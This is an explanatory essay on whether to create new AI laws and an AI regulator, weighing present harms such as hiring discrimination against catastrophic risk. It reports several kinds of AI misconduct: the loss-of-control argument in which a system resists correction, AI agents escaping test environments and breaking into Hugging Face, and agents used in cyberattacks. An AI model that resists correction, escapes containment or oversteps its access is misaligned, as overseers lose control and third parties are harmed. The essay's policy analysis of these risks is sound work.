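# The case for new AI laws and an AI regulator, and the criticism that it overlooks present harms

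## What is a present harm, a speculative harm and an AI regulator?

The debate over AI legislation is about whether governments should pass new AI laws and create a regulator to enforce them, or rely on existing laws and agencies. Some AI safety researchers and a growing number of legislators want new laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The AI regulator they have in mind is a public body with legal power to set rules, check that developers follow them and act against those who don't. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, the risk of very large loss of life or property from a single event. Some also fear existential risk, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control.

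Critics reply that such laws chase harms that may never happen and leave alone the harms AI already does. They have no shared name for this complaint. "Blind-spot critique" is a label for a family of arguments that different people make for different reasons, and none of them uses it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered several versions from the press. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, views talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, who was then president of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserve full attention. So a critic of the industry and one of its executives reached much the same conclusion, presumably not for the same reasons. Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the arguments as premises and conclusions, and they decline to pin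 a whole argument on any one person. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.)

### Two cases

Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring. In 2023, a group of job applicants sued it in a US federal court, in *Mobley v. Workday*. They say its AI tools automatically and unfairly screened out older, minority and disabled people. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims that the software put certain groups at a disadvantage whether or not anybody intended it, known as disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people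 have joined the age part of the case, and a hearing in March 2027 will address whether millions more can sue as a class, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

A speculative harm is one that hasn't happened. For example, somebody with little training in biology could ask a frontier model for help making a pathogen, and if the safeguards failed, thousands of people could die. Some evidence bears on how plausible this is. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2022 researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of which might be deadlier than known ones. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*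 (2026). But generating a candidate molecule is far from making a weapon, and rogue actors' interest doesn't show that they can make one.

The dispute is over which of these two cases legislators should consider when they write a new AI law, and whether they can consider both.

### Four distinctions under one pair of words

A present harm is damage that AI systems in use have already done to identifiable people. "Speculative harm" is the critics' term for damage that has not happened at the feared scale and whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases. The contrast between the two conflates at least four questions: whether the harm has happened, how good the evidence for it is, how large it is, and whether it falls on identifiable people or on everyone.

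If the answers always moved together, one pair of words would do. They don't. A bridge in which engineers have found deep cracks has not fallen, yet the evidence that it may fall is good. Six harms that come up constantly in the debate sort like this:

| Harm | Has it happened? | Evidence | Scale | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes, though individual cases are in dispute | Statistical; the person affected often can't see it | One decision at a time, but vast in total if many employers share a tool | Groups such as older, disabled or minority people |
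| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Strong: the image exists | Severe for each victim, with many victims | Mostly women and girls |
| Chatbot-linked self-harm | Yes, but the chatbot's part is in dispute | Weak on causation | Individual deaths and injuries | Children and adolescents especially |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Yes, short of the worst feared scale | Good that it occurs, often thin on how much AI contributed | From one firm to a national service | Anyone who relies on the system |
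| AI-aided bioweapons | No known mass-casualty case | Indirect: laboratory demonstrations and intelligence warnings | Catastrophic | Potentially everyone |
| Loss of control | Not at the feared scale | Theoretical argument, plus escapes from test environments | Up to extinction | Everyone |

Only sexual deepfakes clearly fit the critics' idea of a present harm. The harm has happened, the evidence is plain and the victims are identifiable. Legislators have also found this harm comparatively easy to act on. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that nearly all US states prohibit such images.

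Discrimination is the critics' standard example of a present harm, but evidence for it is hard to get. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a plaintiff with a disparate-impact claim has to show a statistically significant bad outcome for a protected group. A single rejected applicant can't see such a pattern. Boursorama reports that there have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use them. It is also unclear what to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another, so a system can pass by one definition and fail by another.

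Present harms are not necessarily small, either. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), British MPs and peers discuss the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. They warn that such harms can occur very quickly and at a huge scale, because the systems are fast and widely used. This supports the critics, though the word "catastrophic" tends to obscure the fact that a harm can be vast without happening in one event.

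Self-harm shows the opposite mismatch. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, for instance by discouraging them from seeking help. This harm has happened to identifiable people, but the evidence that chatbots contributed to it is poor. Curl and Rozenshtein list the obstacles to establishing the cause: clinical addiction is easy to confuse with heavy use, many things affect a person's mental health at once, and the companies under suspicion often hold the only data on how people used the product. Anyone who would refuse to legislate on weak evidence would have to hesitate here too, which few of the critics want.

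AI-assisted cyberattacks are hard to classify as either a present or a speculative harm. In November 2026 an attack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He inferred this from the speed and nature of the activity, and investigators have not established who was responsible. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If he is right about the cause, a danger that AI safety researchers warn about has hit a service for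 benefit claimants, whom critics of automated welfare decisions want to protect.

Critics disagree on whether cyberattacks are a present or a speculative harm. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee called the government's fears for human existence exaggerated but included cyberattacks among the near-term risks that mattered more, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*.

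That leaves the two harms that critics most often have in mind when they say "speculative". They differ in the kind of evidence behind them. Researchers can test parts of the bioweapons story now, for instance by checking whether a model gives correct technical help. The classic argument for loss of control is a chain of reasoning, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do.
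2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will probably find it useful to keep running, gather resources and protect that goal from change.
3. A system that can improve itself may come to surpass human abilities quickly.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is too capable to overrule.

One can doubt any of these links. There is now some evidence from actual systems, since AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, but nothing at the feared scale has occurred. In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. It also wrote that no reliable evidence shows existing methods are sufficient to control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which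 relays a Politico report. This lack of evidence is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is.

Swoboda and colleagues find loose vocabulary on both sides, which makes all this worse. Joy Buolamwini, in a book that criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The difference matters for law because someone can think the extinction arguments are bad and still want a statute against catastrophes that come nowhere near ending humanity, such as an engineered disease that kills fifty thousand people.

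### Statutes, regulators, institutes and promises

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. A regulator is the body that applies the rules, using powers the statute gives it to demand documents, inspect, order changes and penalise. A testing institute can only measure and advise unless the law gives it further powers.

The UK shows the difference between the last two. AISI is well regarded for its technical work, but it depends on developers' consent and cannot compel them to submit models for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. In 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, did not submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, which a September 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq called a first for a major model.

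A voluntary commitment is a safety promise by a developer that no law enforces. In autumn 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but said that it left other questions unanswered. Promises of this kind can change what companies do. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Congressman Greg Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." This was a little unfair, since the post itself proposed legislation, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts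 and Lawmakers Warn*. But Casar was right to distinguish promises from laws, because Anthropic could have chosen not to delay.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

*Ex ante* rules try to stop a harm before it occurs. They include licences, compulsory tests before release, independent audits and limits on what a system may do. The strictest form is approval regulation, under which nobody may build or sell a product until a regulator has approved or licensed it. *Ex post* rules respond after something has gone wrong, through duties to report incidents or take down images, and through lawsuits. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability, the duty to pay for damage one has caused, does some of both, because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. Fines are similar, and a state can fine a developer after the fact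 for skipping a precaution even if nobody was hurt.

According to Curl and Rozenshtein, rules that apply before harm occurs are more valuable when the damage is irreversible or comes too fast for a court to help. Compensation cannot undo a pandemic, for example. But legislators have to predict the harm, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses, and a bad prediction restricts harmless activity. Rules that apply after harm occurs let a society learn from what actually goes wrong, but victims have to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. The Workday plaintiffs sued in 2023 and are still arguing over who may join the case.

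Legislators haven't limited rules that apply before harm to catastrophic risks, or rules that apply after it to present harms. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, whose start the state later postponed, targeted algorithmic discrimination and called for risk management and impact assessments in advance. In November 2026 California's attorney general took *ex post* action by suing OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. In the same week a panel advising the state's governor recommended licensed auditors and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

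### Three legal systems at the end of 2026

The EU has a general AI statute, the AI Act, which the Mondaq briefing still ranked as the world's most comprehensive AI-specific law after its recent amendment. The US has no comprehensive federal law, and states have passed their own. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, including frontier safety laws in California and New York. The open question in Washington is whether a national law should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With Democrats about to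 control Congress and a Republican in the White House, it is unclear what will pass. The UK has no statute for frontier models and leaves AI to the existing regulators of each field, an approach called sectoral regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the result "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The government has promised a bill on frontier models. According to a witness in October 2025 evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees each asked for a new regulator, the human rights committee largely because of harms that people already suffer and the business committee largely because of what frontier models might do next.

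## Who calls for new AI laws and a regulator, and why?

Calls for an AI regulator predate both of those committee reports. In July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses what Congress should do about AI: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell said there was "no doubt" that the country would need an agency, MeriTalk reported. He expected AI to eventually account for most US economic output, and he thought anything that large would need an overall regulator.

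Bengio also argued that legislators can't write every protection into a statute, because nobody knows what rules AI will need in three years, whereas an agency can revise its rules as it goes. He added that other governments need a single body to deal with, and that ten federal agencies would struggle to speak for the country together.

Amodei didn't mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave existing ones more power, as long as testing came quickly. He was worried about measurement, and said that if nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, all the regulation will be "a rubber stamp", according to IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*.

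In his 2023 testimony, Russell called for licences, compulsory third-party tests, a kill switch in every model and a right for people to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He also wanted systems recalled from the market if they broke the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Bengio, in his testimony, proposed heavy criminal penalties for using AI to fake somebody's voice or image, by analogy with counterfeiting money. Both are among the researchers best known for warning of catastrophe, but their proposals also covered present harms. Most of the bills that safety campaigners back in 2026 are narrower, and the criticism that present harms are overlooked applies more to them than to the 2023 proposals.

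### From licences to bans

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, has worked out what licensing might look like in practice. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a brief for UK politicians. It proposes to make AISI a statutory regulator that would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers that use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing) to train a model. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage the risks and shut the model down.
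- A compute licence, for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Operators would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence, for firms that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product added no significant capability.

A data centre exactly at the limit would have to run continuously for about three years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted to reach it sooner would need a compute licence or several smaller sites.

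ControlAI also wants to ban some kinds of AI outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The second ban would require developers to give up something they already do. AISI told the UK prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

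ControlAI wrote a second brief for the US, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It proposes the same licences, but commissioners from both parties would run the agency, as they do at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the companies the agency regulates could pay for it.

In September 2026 British and American legislators proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields. ControlAI drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Mondaq (2026). It also advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

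Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that could seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could materially help somebody build such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out that Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law and that MPs often use to put pressure on the government.

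The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, goes further. Besides the permanent ban, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure ControlAI uses. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that wasn't already out, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

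The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already changed their definition of superintelligence considerably. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A court could plausibly have applied the early wording to chatbots already on sale, which match people at a broad range of tasks. The later wording is harder to meet, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as a domain. Sobel's definition avoids comparing AI with people, but an official would have to predict that a system could defeat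 the authorities, ideally before anybody ran it.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Weapons experts can test for the first ability. Deception is much vaguer, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how the department defined it.

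Congressman Ro Khanna announced a third plan a few days later, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. An agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report to the agency. AI that improves itself would be illegal until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved it. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits rather than executives' requests.

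Other proposals are much narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would create no new agency. The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and could order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, that system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

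| Proposal | Before training | Before release | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's UK brief | Licence above 10^25 operations | Licence for products built on a licensed model | AISI, with statutory powers |
| Sobel bill | Ban on superintelligence, limits on precursors | The same ban | UK government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence, pause on other advanced AI, then plans submitted in advance | Approval | New cabinet department |
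| Khanna's plan | Licence, with self-improving AI banned for now | Licence and liability insurance | New federal agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Working shutdown ability | Department of Homeland Security |

The demands differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to another. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported. From the right, Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but objects to the cabinet department, arguing that it would give Washington extraordinary power over the technology and could become politicised. That is a good objection to a department whose head the president can dismiss at will, but it is weaker against ControlAI's bipartisan commission and hardly applies to a rule that companies must be able to switch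 their systems off.

Republicans as well as Democrats have called for new AI rules. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Republicans including Senator Ted Cruz joined Democrats in calling for action that week, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was already writing a bill on catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

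### The argument for compulsory rules

These people disagree about how much to forbid, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument. None of them sets it out in exactly this form:

1. Competition punishes a developer that takes more care than its rivals.
2. Developers set their own safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.
3. Nobody outside the companies has guaranteed access to check.
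4. Existing law mostly applies once a product is in use, and some of the danger comes earlier.
5. The prospect of paying damages can't deter a harm that is larger than the company causing it.
6. So a public body with legal powers has to set rules and check them before harm occurs.

Safety work takes time, so competition discourages it. If one company spends three extra months testing a model and its rival doesn't, the rival gets the customers. A statute removes this disadvantage by making both companies wait. But it only binds companies within its jurisdiction, so people who agree that competition discourages safety work can still disagree about whether to pass a law or try to stay ahead of China.

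Casar says that commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He exaggerates a little, since many industries write some of their own standards, but a drug company can't decide for itself that its drug is safe enough to sell. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thinks the companies should decide. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes him as saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than those who build the technology.

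Johnson is right that developers know the most about their models, but they can still have reasons to release a model too early. Bengio argued in 2023 that legislators should create an agency because they can't foresee what technical rules will be needed. No one proposes that members of Congress test models themselves.

Amodei's point about measurement is a more serious difficulty, because an agency can't enforce a safety threshold that nobody knows how to measure. AISI said in its letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The US equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press. A new law would not by itself give either body better tests, but it could pay for the research and give the testers access to the models.

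Both governments currently rely on the companies for that access. AISI needs their consent. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, said it gets harder to understand why models do what they do as they grow more powerful, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If so, outsiders who can see only the finished product will know less and less about it.

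Opponents of new statutes correctly say that AI is already subject to the law of negligence, consumer protection, employment and so on. For example, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* rely on discrimination law that isn't specific to AI. The EU's technology chief has said that the AI Act suffices, which is an argument against a further European law. But it gives Johnson little support, because the AI Act is itself a compulsory statute of the kind he opposes.

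Most of these laws, however, start to apply when somebody sells or uses a product. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, so a check before release would have come too late. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that existing law can be used against a developer for what its agents do, but only afterwards. New legislation can leave the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that it might not have applied to the breach.

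### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability is supposed to make companies careful without anybody telling them what to do. If a company has to pay for all the damage it causes, it will take any precaution that costs less than the damage it expects to prevent. This doesn't work when the damage is more than the company can pay.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But a court can't take more from the company than it has, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion.

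Now suppose the company could remove the risk completely by spending $3 billion. Society would be $7 billion better off on average, while the company would be at least $2 billion worse off. If the company cares only about money, it won't spend the $3 billion, even if courts are quick, victims always win and everybody agrees on the 1%.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *H* the harm, *W* the company's worth and *C* the cost of a precaution that removes the risk. The precaution is worth taking for society if *C* < *p* × *H*. When the harm exceeds the company's worth, lawyers call the company judgment-proof, and it gains from the precaution only if *C* < *p* × *W*. Liability therefore gives the company too little incentive to take the precaution whenever *C* falls between *p* × *W* and *p* × *H*, and that range widens as the possible harm grows.

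Donald Trump has made the opposite argument. In September 2026 he told reporters that AI companies won't let anything go wrong because "their companies are at stake", according to Common Dreams. In the example, the company is at stake, which gives it a reason to spend up to $1 billion on safety, but the precaution costs $3 billion.

A regulator's fines have the same ceiling, since a company can't pay more than it is worth, but the regulator can fine the company for skipping the precaution whether or not a disaster follows. If the regulator always notices, a $4 billion fine would make a $3 billion precaution the cheaper choice. If it notices half the time, an $8 billion fine would do the same. The company could afford either fine. The fine works because the company's chance of facing it is far higher than one in a hundred. The case for a regulator therefore depends heavily on access, because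 a regulator can't punish companies for skipping precautions if it can't see whether they take them.

Compulsory insurance, which Khanna's plan includes, is another way around the ceiling. In the example, the precaution would pay for itself once the company faced $300 billion of liability, so $200 billion of cover on top of the company's own worth would be enough. But the premium would have to fall when the company took the precaution, or the insurance would give it no reason to do so, and the insurer would need to inspect the company as well to set that premium. It is unclear who would sell that much cover for a risk with no past claims to price it by. Khanna would require the insurance before release, which would leave out accidents during training and testing.

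Prison sentences for individuals, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, don't depend on the company's worth. They may deter people from deliberately evading a ban, but they are less suited to honest disagreements about whether a model needed another month of testing.

The example shows that liability can fail for very large harms, but not how strict a regulator should be. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the $3 billion precaution is a waste of money, even if a regulator orders it. If the company is worth $1 trillion, liability works again, at least in theory. Nobody knows the real probability, so a regulator would have to decide which precautions are worth their cost with little evidence.

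The ceiling on liability also helps explain why the campaigners concentrate on catastrophe. A large AI company can easily afford to compensate a person whom its software wrongly rejected for a job, so the ceiling doesn't matter there. The problem for victims of discrimination is that they often can't find out what happened to them. That is also a reason for regulation, but it supports different rules, such as requiring companies to tell applicants about automated decisions.

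### How well have voluntary promises worked?

Much of the case for new laws rests on the concern that companies won't reliably keep their safety promises. Four days before the 2023 hearing, seven companies promised President Joe Biden that they would test their models internally and externally before release. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that this wasn't enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers in several countries promised to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. According to ControlAI, the UK's technology secretary at the time, Peter Kyle, said that Labour would work to make the commitments mandatory, but no such law had appeared by late 2026.

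Anthropic is the most revealing case because it takes the dangers seriously. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the competition premise. The change may have been reasonable, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But if so, the original pledge was weakest when rivals were close, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

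Anthropic's decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI is evidence both for and against new AI laws. Developers had apparently been cooperating without any law until then, but AISI could do nothing when one of them stopped.

The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to have succeeded or failed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. No court can enforce it. The prospect of bad publicity and an angry president might well stop a signatory from dismissing its auditors, but a president can lose interest.

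However, Anthropic decided in November to delay training its next model and lost time in a fierce race by doing so, so voluntary promises are not worthless. The record is short, and much of it concerns one company. It supports the more limited claim that a developer can withdraw or rewrite a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. That claim doesn't imply that anyone at the company acted in bad faith.

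### Would rules cost the lead over China?

Trump's main objection to regulation is that AI is a race. He said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, Roll Call reported. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard.

This objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed end. New departments take a long time to hire people and write rules, and during that time American companies could not train or fine-tune a covered system, but Chinese companies could. An audit that runs alongside training, or a duty to report incidents, would delay companies far less, but Trump's argument doesn't distinguish these measures from a pause.

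Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, concedes that a national law can't stop somebody from building superintelligence elsewhere and says that only agreements between countries can, according to Mynet. Both superintelligence bills therefore tell their governments to seek a worldwide ban. Sanders compared this with the nuclear arms treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The treaty suggests that rivals may be willing to bargain, but compliance with an AI ban would be harder to check, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home unless there is an international agreement first.

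The British government made a similar argument about its own powers when members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to be able to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office answered that the UK can't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere, Mondaq reported. That is true, but the power to shut down British data centres might still be useful when the problem is in one of them.

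Russell rejects the idea that a race to superintelligence has a winner, and compares building it to Russian roulette. If nobody can control the result, the country that gets there first loses along with everyone else. Whether this answers Trump depends on how likely loss of control is, and there are only personal estimates of that. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such estimates come from well-informed people but are not derived from past cases, and someone who thinks the true figure is one in ten thousand will care much more about the lead over China.

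### What the public wants

In September 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". This doesn't show support for any particular remedy, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still distrust a federal agency to slow it down.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. The question is better for mentioning a drawback, but "safety and data security" covers everything from leaked medical records to human extinction, so the result gives little support to any particular bill. In British polling, 89% favoured an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. This is the closest match to what campaigners ask for, but the question named no drawback, and people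 tend to agree with proposals presented that way.

These answers also don't show that voters share the campaigners' priorities. In another AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, the Los Angeles Times reported. People who want AI regulated may be thinking of their electricity bills, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce.

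Burnham has accepted much of the campaigners' diagnosis without accepting their remedy. On 30 November 2026 he told MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. He proposed four guardrails, which appear in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
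- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The middle two guardrails are close to what Purser's institute wants and what several US bills would require. Burnham hopes that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and repeated that the government will pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to strengthen their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its duties would fall mainly on potential targets, not on the developers whose models might help attackers.

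Burnham asked developers for transparency and responsibility, and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He did not announce a frontier AI law or a regulator. The Straits Times reported that he admitted the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit to act. But nothing he announced would require a company to let AISI test a model before the summit.

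## What would an AI regulator do?

Most current plans for an AI regulator resemble the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which starts from three problems. A model can develop dangerous abilities that its developer didn't expect. Once many people use the model, the developer can't reliably stop them from misusing it. Models also spread, because developers publish them, rivals imitate them or thieves steal them. A regulator that waited until a hospital or bank bought a model would therefore often act too late.

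The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, though being listed didn't commit anyone to every claim. They gave the regulator's work three parts:

- Standards: companies, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives work out what a careful developer does, and governments can later turn the results into law.
- Visibility: developers register and report what they are building, auditors check them, and the law protects employees who disclose dangers.
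- Compliance: an authority can publicise violations, fine companies, exclude them from the market or, at the strictest, require a licence.

A regulator needs standards before it can issue licences, because it has to judge applicants against them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that good tests for dangerous abilities barely existed. They wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of the time could be excessive. They also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing AI, and that rules for frontier models should add to that work.

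The same parts appear in newer proposals, including some from the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. IBTimes UK reported that the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. ControlAI would start with licences instead of taking the gradual approach.

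### Licences, principles and disclosure

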